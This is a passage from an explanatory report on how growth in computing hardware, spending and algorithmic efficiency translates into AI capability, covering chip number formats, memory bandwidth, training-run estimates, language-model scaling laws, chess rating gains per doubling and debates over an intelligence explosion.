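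The pace of improvement has varied greatly. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. Improvement then accelerated sharply. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* gives Nordhaus's rates for later periods as less than 30 per cent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 per cent from 1980 to 2001. Someone who extended the earlier rate from 1980 would have expected at most a 190-fold improvement in twenty years, but growth of 80 per cent a year gives more than 120,000-fold.

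Much of Nordhaus's data came from Moravec's book *Mind Children*, so the series is not an independent check on the trend Moravec used. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, updated the record to include new types of chip and cloud computing. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

### The same chip at 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits

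A computer stores each number as a string of bits. With 32 bits it can distinguish about 4.3 billion values, with 16 bits 65,536, with 8 bits 256, and with 4 bits only 16. Shorter numbers are less exact, but chips can multiply and move them faster. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have learned to work with shorter and shorter numbers. Epoch AI thinks they have now made most of the easy gains, since numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits.

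The table gives the rated speeds of three NVIDIA chips in trillions of operations per second. The first two columns cover Blackwell, the chip in NVIDIA's GB200 systems, and Blackwell Ultra, the chip in its GB300 systems. The Blackwell ratings come from NVIDIA, and the ratings for a single Blackwell Ultra come from Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. The figures for Rubin, the next generation, are NVIDIA's preliminary ones.

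| | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 40 | 1.3 | 33 |
| 32-bit | 80 | 80 | 130 |
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 8-bit, whole numbers only | 5,000 | 165 | 250 |
| 4-bit | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes a second) | 8 | 8 | 22 |

Blackwell Ultra is 188 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers, although the rough rule that halving the bits doubles the speed predicts only a factor of eight. Most of the difference comes from the step between 32 and 16 bits, because the tensor cores handle the shorter formats while slower, general-purpose units do full 32-bit arithmetic. If the tensor cores round 32-bit numbers before multiplying them, the 32-bit rating rises from 80 trillion to 1,250 trillion operations per second.

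Advertised speeds are often higher still. Tensor cores can skip some of the work when two numbers in every group of four are zero, which doubles the 16-bit and 8-bit ratings of both Blackwell chips. NVIDIA quotes the doubled ratings in its main specifications, but the table above gives the undoubled ones. Comparing one chip's doubled rating with another's undoubled rating would misstate their relative speed by a factor of two.

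Which of two chips is faster can depend on how many bits they use to represent each number. NVIDIA designed Blackwell Ultra for running AI models, and it is one and a half times as fast as Blackwell at 4 bits. It is no faster at 8, 16 or 32 bits, and about 30 times slower at 64 bits, the format that many scientific simulations need. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra at 16 bits and 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits.

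### Why chips run below their rated speed

*Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on how to measure computing, says the main drawback of the usual measures is that data sheets give peak speeds. A chip needs a constant supply of numbers to run at its peak, and its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read from or write to its memory each second, is often too low to provide that supply.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 100 gigabytes, and runs on one Blackwell Ultra. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every parameter and do about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. Reading the parameters at 8 trillion bytes a second takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.04 milliseconds at the rated 8-bit speed, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. A chip with ten times the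 FLOP/s but the same memory would produce tokens hardly any faster for this user.

Serving many users together helps because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. In this example, reading and arithmetic take equally long with about 300 users. In practice, each user's conversation also takes up memory and bandwidth, which limits how many users a chip can serve.

Training makes better use of the arithmetic units because the chips process large batches of text at once. The chips still have to exchange results, though, and some wait while others finish. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, its H100 chips reached roughly 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed.

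Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed for years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only every 4.1. Over a decade, those rates multiply speed by about 20 and bandwidth by about 5. Rubin departs from this pattern, with 2.75 times the bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra and 2.3 times its 4-bit speed.

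Another measure of hardware speed is how much work a system does for users. The testing company Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing software to measure how many agents a system can run at once while responding within a time limit. The technology site Wccftech reports 57.5 agents per chip for NVIDIA's GB300 system and 1.4 for the older H200, a 41-fold difference. According to the hardware seller Exxact, the H200 has two-fifths of the 8-bit speed and three-fifths of the memory bandwidth of the GB300's chip, Blackwell Ultra, so neither rating comes close to predicting the 41-fold difference. Faster connections between chips and the use of 4-bit numbers probably account for part of the gap. The time limit may also exaggerate it, because a system that can barely meet the limit can run very few agents.

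### From one chip to a training run

The number of chips in a training run depends on how many exist and what share of them the developer can get. Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, using each chip's peak 8-bit speed. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI had access to roughly 1.7 million. The example below starts from these figures and uses assumed values for the share of OpenAI's chips in a single run, the share of peak speed they reach, and the run's duration.

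| Step | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in operation worldwide | 16 million H100-equivalents | 16 million |
| Share available to OpenAI | 10.6% | 1.7 million |
| Share used for one training run | 10% | 170,000 |
| Peak 16-bit speed of each | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Share of peak reached | 40% | 6.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Duration | 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds | 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

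The result is close to the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025. Colossus 2, the largest known data center in November 2026, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Using all of it for 90 days at the same share of peak would give a total about nine times as large.

Only one row of the table is about the speed of a chip. A developer can double training compute by using chips that are twice as fast, but also by spending more money to use twice as many chips or train for twice as long. The run in the table uses 367 million chip-hours, which would cost about $730 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. For any run, training compute is the budget multiplied by the number of operations per dollar.

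This makes it possible to separate the effects of money and hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Each dollar must therefore have bought about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before. Measured in doublings, spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest, so a forecaster who extrapolates training compute is mostly extrapolating companies' willingness to spend. Kurzweil's second equation similarly separated the resources that people devote to computing from computing speed.

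### Why current growth rates differ

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates for AI computing, and the fastest-growing quantity in the table doubles about four times as often as the slowest.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |
| Total computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
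| Computing power of the largest data center, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, over one year | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

The first row comes closest to measuring progress in hardware alone. To calculate it, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the result unchanged. Epoch AI then divided the total for all chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation.

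Speed per dollar grew unevenly, rising only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The period covers just three years and one large change of chip generation, so it is weak evidence for a steady rate. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the growth rate is 36 to 66 per cent a year. For the longer period since the early 2010s, it estimates a doubling every 2.5 years, or about 32 per cent a year.

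Prices also include profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e chip offered two and a half times as much speed per dollar as NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra at the end of 2025. For the TPU, Epoch AI used what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but for Blackwell Ultra it used what customers pay NVIDIA, which includes NVIDIA's large margin. If NVIDIA cut its prices, Blackwell Ultra's speed per dollar would rise without any change in the chip.

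The second row adds the growth in spending. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5, which is also the yearly growth factor for computing power sold. The match is only approximate because that spending also pays for buildings and power. In 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a surge of orders, computing power sold grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022 includes that surge and is based on all available chips instead of each quarter's sales.

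Counting chips would give yet another growth rate. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip company Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's TPUs by about 65 per cent, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from an index that also includes memory and communication between chips, which often limit models already in use. New chips improve on old ones by more on this index than in FLOP/s. The index measures how much work agents can do, and it could rise just as fast even if agents never became more capable.

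Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips partly because leading developers have taken a growing share of that supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the chips in operation at the end of that year. If they started at 20 per cent and both growth rates continued, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than the world's supply. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

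## How much performance extra computing buys

Forecasting capability from the growth of training compute also requires knowing how much each increase improves performance. Researchers have measured this for language models, board games, weather forecasts and several other tasks.

### The case for computing as a proxy

Rich Sutton made the best-known case for computing in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge "by a large margin". During a single project, the available computing hardly changes, so researchers improve their programs by building in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a rival method that can use much more of it takes the lead.

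Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Lenat's Cyc, a large project with millions of handwritten assertions, took the approach that Sutton thinks loses.

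Sutton makes a strong argument about which methods win when computing grows, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how much a tenfold increase would improve performance. Software is also essential to the argument, because people had to invent effective forms of search and learning, the two methods Sutton says seem to improve without limit as computing grows.

Jacob Cannell made the more quantitative claim in 2022 that the capability of the best systems, both brains and machines, follows their total training compute. A brain's training compute is the number of operations it performs during the years in which it learns. Cannell estimated 10^11 operations for a roundworm, 10^17 for a honey bee, 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 3 × 10^23 for the language model GPT-3 and 10^25 for a human. The order looks right, and few other single numbers would rank the four animals so well.

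But Cannell ranked the systems by judgment, and many of the AI systems do such different things that comparing them directly means little. A ranking also can't show how much more capable a system becomes with ten times the computing. Cannell limited the claim to flexible and efficient learning systems. The limit is needed because the list includes the computers that secured the Ethereum cryptocurrency, which had learned nothing despite performing 5 × 10^28 operations, more than any brain or AI system listed.

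### A scaling law for prediction error

For language models, the relation is much more precise. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its prediction error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates this error to the size of the run. The best-known example comes from researchers at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models and in 2022 published the fit

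L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict another person's next word with certainty. Training takes about 6ND operations, and developers get the most from extra computing by increasing N and D in equal proportion. Ten times the computing therefore allows about 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as much text.

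DeepMind's own model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The table starts from those figures.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error from limited size | Error from limited text | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

Ten times the computing lowers the total error by less than 4 per cent, but it lowers the avoidable part, the error above 1.69, by 29 per cent. A hundred times the computing halves the avoidable part. The equation's constants hold for one kind of model and one kind of text, and better training methods would change them. The equation predicts only the error on text, so predicting whether a model can repair a program or pass an examination requires a second relation, between error and success at that task.

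### Rating points per doubling in chess

Chess has the longest record of any task. A program looks ahead through possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies with each level. If each side always had ten moves to choose from, the program would have to examine 10,000 positions to look four levels ahead and a million to look six levels ahead.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that searching one level deeper takes about six times the computing speed. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of the chess program Belle against each other that differed only in how deeply they searched. Each extra level added about 200 Elo points at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less at higher ratings. Together, these figures imply a gain of about 77 points per doubling of speed in the lower range.

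Other estimates are close to this. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 points, or 60 per doubling. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling, across programs from 1957 to 2019.

The effect of extra computing changes greatly over the range these averages cover. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) had Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, play against itself with half the thinking time, then halved the time again, twelve times in all. The table groups the results into sets of four doublings.

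| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1,903 to 2,802 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2,802 to 3,205 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | 24 |

The same program gained about nine times as much per doubling at the slow end as at the fast end. The gains from individual doublings were erratic, partly because some were measured over only 100 games, and matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. But neither problem could easily produce such a steep decline. Where the decline begins depends on the program. Houdini 3, an older program, kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 had fallen below that rate by about 1 million.

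### Old programs on new machines, and the reverse

Programs and computers improved together, so the historical record alone can't show how much each contributed to performance. Running a new program on an old machine, or an old program on a new one, separates the two effects.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. The estimate relied on general ratings of processor speed. In 2021 Hippke replaced these with measurements of how fast Stockfish ran on old processors, which moved the date to 1997. That year, IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov, and the chess programs then available for ordinary PCs did not reach his level until about 2006. Better software was therefore worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

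The comments on *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) include the opposite experiment. Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s, was rated 2,415 on a Pentium computer of its day. With about 200 times the computing, it gained 274 points but remained more than 900 points behind Stockfish 13 on the same hardware. By this measure, hardware accounted for 23 per cent of the progress over 25 years and software for 77 per cent.

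But the split between hardware and software depends on which improvement comes first. Hippke's results for the slowed-down Stockfish 8 make it possible to estimate performance for all four combinations of an old or new program with an old or new machine.

| | Mid-1990s computer | About 200 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2,870 | 3,302 |

The total gain from the top left to the bottom right is 887 points. If the hardware improves first, it adds 274 points, or 31 per cent of the total. If the software improves first, the same hardware adds about 430 points, or nearly half, because Stockfish makes better use of it. The percentages are rough because the ratings come from different lists. Even with better data, they would still depend on the order, because part of the gain comes from the two improvements strengthening each other.

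A test over a shorter period compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Good home computers became about eight times as fast between those years. Hippke found that the older version gained 189 points from eight times the computing and needed 32 times the computing to match the newer one. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke divided 189 by these gaps and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress.

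That overstates hardware's share, because the gaps compare the two versions with equal computing and so measure only software. Adding hardware's 189 points to each gap gives totals of 568 and 820 points, and hardware supplied 33 and 23 per cent of them respectively. Counting doublings gives a similar answer, with three from hardware (a factor of 8) and five from software (a factor of 32).

Faster hardware may also explain some of the progress in software. Stockfish's developers test their changes by having the engine play thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1997.

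### Five fields compared

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same relation in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they collected data on performance and the computing used, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing. They then repeated the analysis on the changes from one observation to the next. This test is stricter because any two quantities that rise for decades will appear closely related, even if neither causes the other.

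| Field and measure | Effect of ten times the computing | R², levels | R², changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo rating | 242 points higher | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Go, Elo rating | 246 points higher | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Temperature error, 3 days ahead | 0.33 °F lower | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Temperature error, 7 days ahead | 0.30 °F lower | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Protein folding, score out of 100 | 6.7 points higher | 0.87 | 0.95 |
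| Oil, share of BP's wells that succeed | 43 percentage points higher | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Thompson and colleagues concluded from the first R² column that computing explains 49 to 94 per cent of the variation in performance. These percentages do not measure how much of the progress faster computers caused. In chess the figure is 88 per cent, but in the experiments with old and new programs, hardware accounted for between a quarter and a half of the progress. Later programs had both faster machines and better software, so the variation attributed to computing includes the effects of whatever improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this in their conclusion, where they count the changes in algorithms needed to use more computing as part of computing's contribution.

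The second R² column is much lower for most fields. Thompson and colleagues point out that this test relies on the effect being immediate, although programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. They base their case for causation mainly on experiments within each field. For example, the US weather agency NOAA can let a forecast that normally must finish in one hour run for two hours and check whether it becomes more accurate. Such experiments are good evidence that computing helps, but they don't confirm the percentages.

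There is less evidence for proteins and oil. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from a protein-folding competition and could work out how much computing was used for only five models. For oil, they dropped three of the four companies because their data was sparse or unreliable, which left BP. They also had to allow for the growing scarcity of easy wells, which they estimated lowered BP's success rate by 14 percentage points a year at a fixed level of computing. BP's computing rose 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at the estimated 43 points per tenfold increase would have added about 230 percentage points. The estimated effects of computing and scarcity are both very large and nearly cancel, so a small error in one would considerably change the other.

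A second set of protein data separates the effect of computing from that of software. Rosetta@home, which uses idle time on volunteers' computers, ran the same software with different amounts of computing. Computing explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in performance, as one would expect when nothing else changed, but that percentage doesn't measure the size of the gain. The fitted coefficients imply that ten times the computing added only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. (The paper's text gives gains of 3 to 8 per cent, which doesn't match its coefficients.) Across the five competition models, which also differed in their methods, the gain was 6.7 points. Most of that gain probably came from better methods, including those of DeepMind's AlphaFold programs.

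### Hardware and software gains side by side

Grace compared hardware with software across six areas of computing, and estimated the software gains in a typical area by subtracting the approximate contribution of faster machines from the total improvement. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware, so hardware supplied between half and two-thirds of the total.

Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs by about one handicap stone a year over three decades. Hardware seemed to account for about half of the improvement in both games. The largest number anyone had factored into primes grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousandfold, but Grace could not tell how much of this progress was due to hardware. Some programs for planning problems had doubled in speed each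 year on fixed hardware. Programs for a class of logic puzzles had improved by only 5 to 15 per cent a year in recent competitions.

Grace warned that several of these cases had attracted attention because software had done well in them, and that progress is often fastest on whatever is easiest to measure. The comparison also stops in 2013, and AI Impacts notes that machine learning has advanced much faster since then. It is still useful evidence that software mattered about as much as hardware in several unrelated fields, well before large language models.

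### The argument that exponential computing gives linear progress

In a 2018 series for CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. The ratings of the best programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing speed and the efficiency of algorithms had both grown exponentially. Felten saw the same pattern outside chess, noting that computing had improved about ten-billion-fold but people's happiness had not grown by nearly as much.

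Felten then supposed that designing better machines is like chess, so a machine of intelligence I improves its successors at a rate proportional to log I, or dI/dt = log I in suitable units. If I doubles from one million to two million, the rate of improvement rises by only 5 per cent. Intelligence then grows roughly as t × log t, barely faster than linearly.

Kurzweil also argued for logarithmic returns, but he multiplied the logarithm by W, which produced a double exponential. Felten's logarithm replaces I altogether, so the two models predict very different futures even though both assume logarithmic returns.

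*Complexity no Bar to AI* describes and disputes a related argument by the technology writer Ramez Naam. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of that mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice the work, so it could design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be only 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so self-improvement would stall.

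*Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that Naam's calculation holds resources fixed, although an AI could use more computers or more time. A problem that is extremely hard to solve perfectly may also be easy to solve almost perfectly. Theorists call problems like finding the shortest tour of 1.9 million cities intractable, yet programs have found a tour within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. In chess and Go, the work grows exponentially with the number of moves searched ahead, but computers now beat every human player at both. A small advantage in solving problems may be enough to win most of the time.

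### What "linear" means

The chess evidence also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Elo ratings are based on the logarithm of the odds. If one player is rated d points above another, the odds, meaning the stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's, are 10^(d/400). A player with a lead of 100 rating points is expected to take 64 per cent of the total score, and every 400 rating points multiplies the odds by ten.

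A steady gain of 50 points a year therefore multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by 1.33 each year, and by about 18 in a decade. Measured by odds, chess programs improved exponentially, although the games and programs are the same as in the "linear" version. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds by about four, so the odds rise in proportion to computing raised to the power of 0.6.

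Readers raised this objection, and Felten answered it in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse, but argued that the Elo rating is the natural measure of skill. The US Chess Federation had divided players into classes 200 points wide long before the singularity debate. One reader replied that chess results only put players in order, so any number attached to their skill is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but thought other tasks had a natural measure, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly.

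Even an improvement in error rate can be judged in more than one way. Grace points out that one more percentage point of accuracy probably makes a translation program far more useful when it is already above 90 per cent than when it is at 30. Improvements under the scaling law are ambiguous in the same way. Reducing the error from 1.937 to 1.865 raises the typical probability of the correct next token by just 7 per cent, but over a passage of 100 tokens those gains multiply, and the model gives the actual passage a probability more than 1,300 times as high.

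The right scale can depend on the purpose of the forecast. A chess player choosing a sparring partner might care about rating points, while someone betting on a match might care about odds. Forecasting a feedback loop, as with the returns ratio, requires a measure of how much research a better machine can do, and neither Elo points nor the odds of winning at chess measure that. Felten's chess graph is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, and it would be equally weak evidence for one if redrawn as an exponential.

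Changing the scale can't remove a ceiling, however, because no player can do better than always making the best move. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put the rating of perfect chess play at around 3,600, when the best programs were at 3,400 to 3,500. One rating list had Stockfish 14 at 3,745 by 2021, but lists set their zero points differently, so this doesn't show that Regan was wrong. A program that already plays perfectly, such as Hutter's player of noughts and crosses, would gain nothing from a faster computer.

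### A separate exchange rate for each task

When the method and task are fixed, the amount of computing predicts performance well. A language model's error falls smoothly as computing increases, and the chess program Stockfish gets steadily weaker as it is slowed down. But the gain from extra computing on one task doesn't carry over to others. Ten times the computing multiplies the odds of winning at chess by about four, reduces the error of a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree, and adds less than a point to Rosetta's protein scores. No general law connects these figures, so anyone predicting performance has to measure the gain for the task in question.

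The measurement also has to come from near the performance level being forecast. Chess programmers commonly assume a gain of 70 points per doubling. That rule predicts a gain of 280 points over the last four doublings in Hippke's experiment, but Stockfish 8 gained 97.

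## How software and running time change what computing buys

Hippke's experiments measured how extra computing affected a fixed chess program. AI developers keep improving their programs, and they can also let a finished model work longer on each question. Either change can raise performance without more training compute.

### Effective compute

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. A year later it has four times the computing, and its researchers have found methods that reach any given score with a third of the operations. The new run takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the old methods would need 12 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. The company's effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date, has therefore risen twelvefold.

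If both rates continue for a second year, effective compute will be 144 times its starting level, while FLOP alone will have grown 16-fold. Software accounts for 44 per cent of the growth, measured in doublings.

This calculation assumes that better methods save the same share of computing in a small training run as in a large one, which may be badly wrong.

### Two ways to measure the gain from software

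One can ask how much less computing it now takes to reach an old score, or how much higher a score the same computing now reaches. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did both. They gave each model a single capability estimate, C, based on its results on several benchmarks, and related it to training compute, F, with the equation

C = k log F + b.

The constant k measures how much extra computing helps, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so better methods cannot explain why the larger ones score higher. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the computing adds about 0.39 to a model's capability estimate.

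Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 a year with training compute held fixed. To get one year's increase from computing alone, a developer would need to multiply training compute by exp(0.297/k), or about 6, where k is 0.168.

The conversion is also the least reliable step. The first two Llama families gave values of k near 0.2, which imply efficiency gains of 4 to 5 times a year. Llama 3.1 gave 0.12, which implies 20 times a year, because a lower k attributes less of the improvement to extra computing and more to software. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but have no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is from 1 (no gain) to 50 times a year.

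*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares models from Alibaba's Qwen family at equal computing levels. The improvements had the same effect as multiplying computing by 1 to 10 each year, with higher values over longer periods.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 900

Most estimates for training concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Tadepalli reports that Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That makes developers 2.7 times as efficient each year (95 per cent range 1.8 to 6.3). For image recognition, the halving time was 9 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold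 a year.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a much wider range, from 3 to 60 times a year. The top figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. That figure is for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can match a capability someone else has already reached. The median trend in the same data was 16 times a year, and the author forecast 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

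Catching up may take less computing partly because a developer can train a small model to imitate a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model's training compute then does not include the computing used to produce the stronger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

Estimates based on prices are higher still. Tadepalli cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the level. That analysis used prices per token, which can mislead when models write longer answers. If the price per token falls tenfold but a newer model writes five times as many tokens, answering a question still costs half as much as before.

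In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year among the models that offered the best value. To isolate the effect of software, they looked at open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Any company can offer to run such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining gain was a factor of about 3 each year, or 3.2 on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond.

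That figure has a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 6.8, and the rate depends heavily on the level of performance. Among models of all kinds, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but by a factor of only 1.7 for the lowest.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

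The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by a factor of 75 a year, and slows to a factor of 4.7 a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies are running at a loss, so prices may have fallen further than costs.

| What falls | Times per year | What the figure includes |
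|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute for fixed performance | 2.7 | better methods |
| Training compute for a fixed capability estimate (Ho and colleagues) | 6 | better methods, including longer reasoning |
| Training compute to catch up with an earlier model (MIRI) | 16 to 60 | better methods and probably help from stronger models |
| Running cost of a fixed score, open models, hardware removed (Gundlach and colleagues) | about 3 | better methods and smaller models |
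| Running cost of a fixed score, all models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 | the same, plus hardware and competition |
| Running cost of a fixed score, five benchmarks (Roodman and Bye) | 13 | the same |
| Price per token for fixed performance | 9 to 900 | the same, but not the length of answers |

Even with the effect of hardware removed, the running-cost figure doesn't measure software alone, because developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. Besides distilling a small model, they can train it on far more text than would be optimal under DeepMind's scaling law. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times the training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold.

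The training figures are the relevant ones for effective compute. Multiplying the growth in chips by the 13-fold fall in running costs would count better hardware twice, because better hardware accounts for part of that fall.

Prices may not keep falling this fast. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* suggests that certain abilities require a minimum number of parameters. That seems especially likely for tasks that depend on stored facts, since developers have made little progress in fitting more facts into each parameter.

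### Gains that grow with the scale of computing

The analysis of 231 models implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models with and without specific innovations. Most of the innovations cut the computing needed by less than half. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but using them all together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Including published estimates for innovations they had not tested raised the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

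The missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. Developers then switched to transformers, which can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending both trends to the computing levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. By 2023, the gain from all changes is a factor of about 3,360.

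| Change | Gain at 2023 computing levels |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
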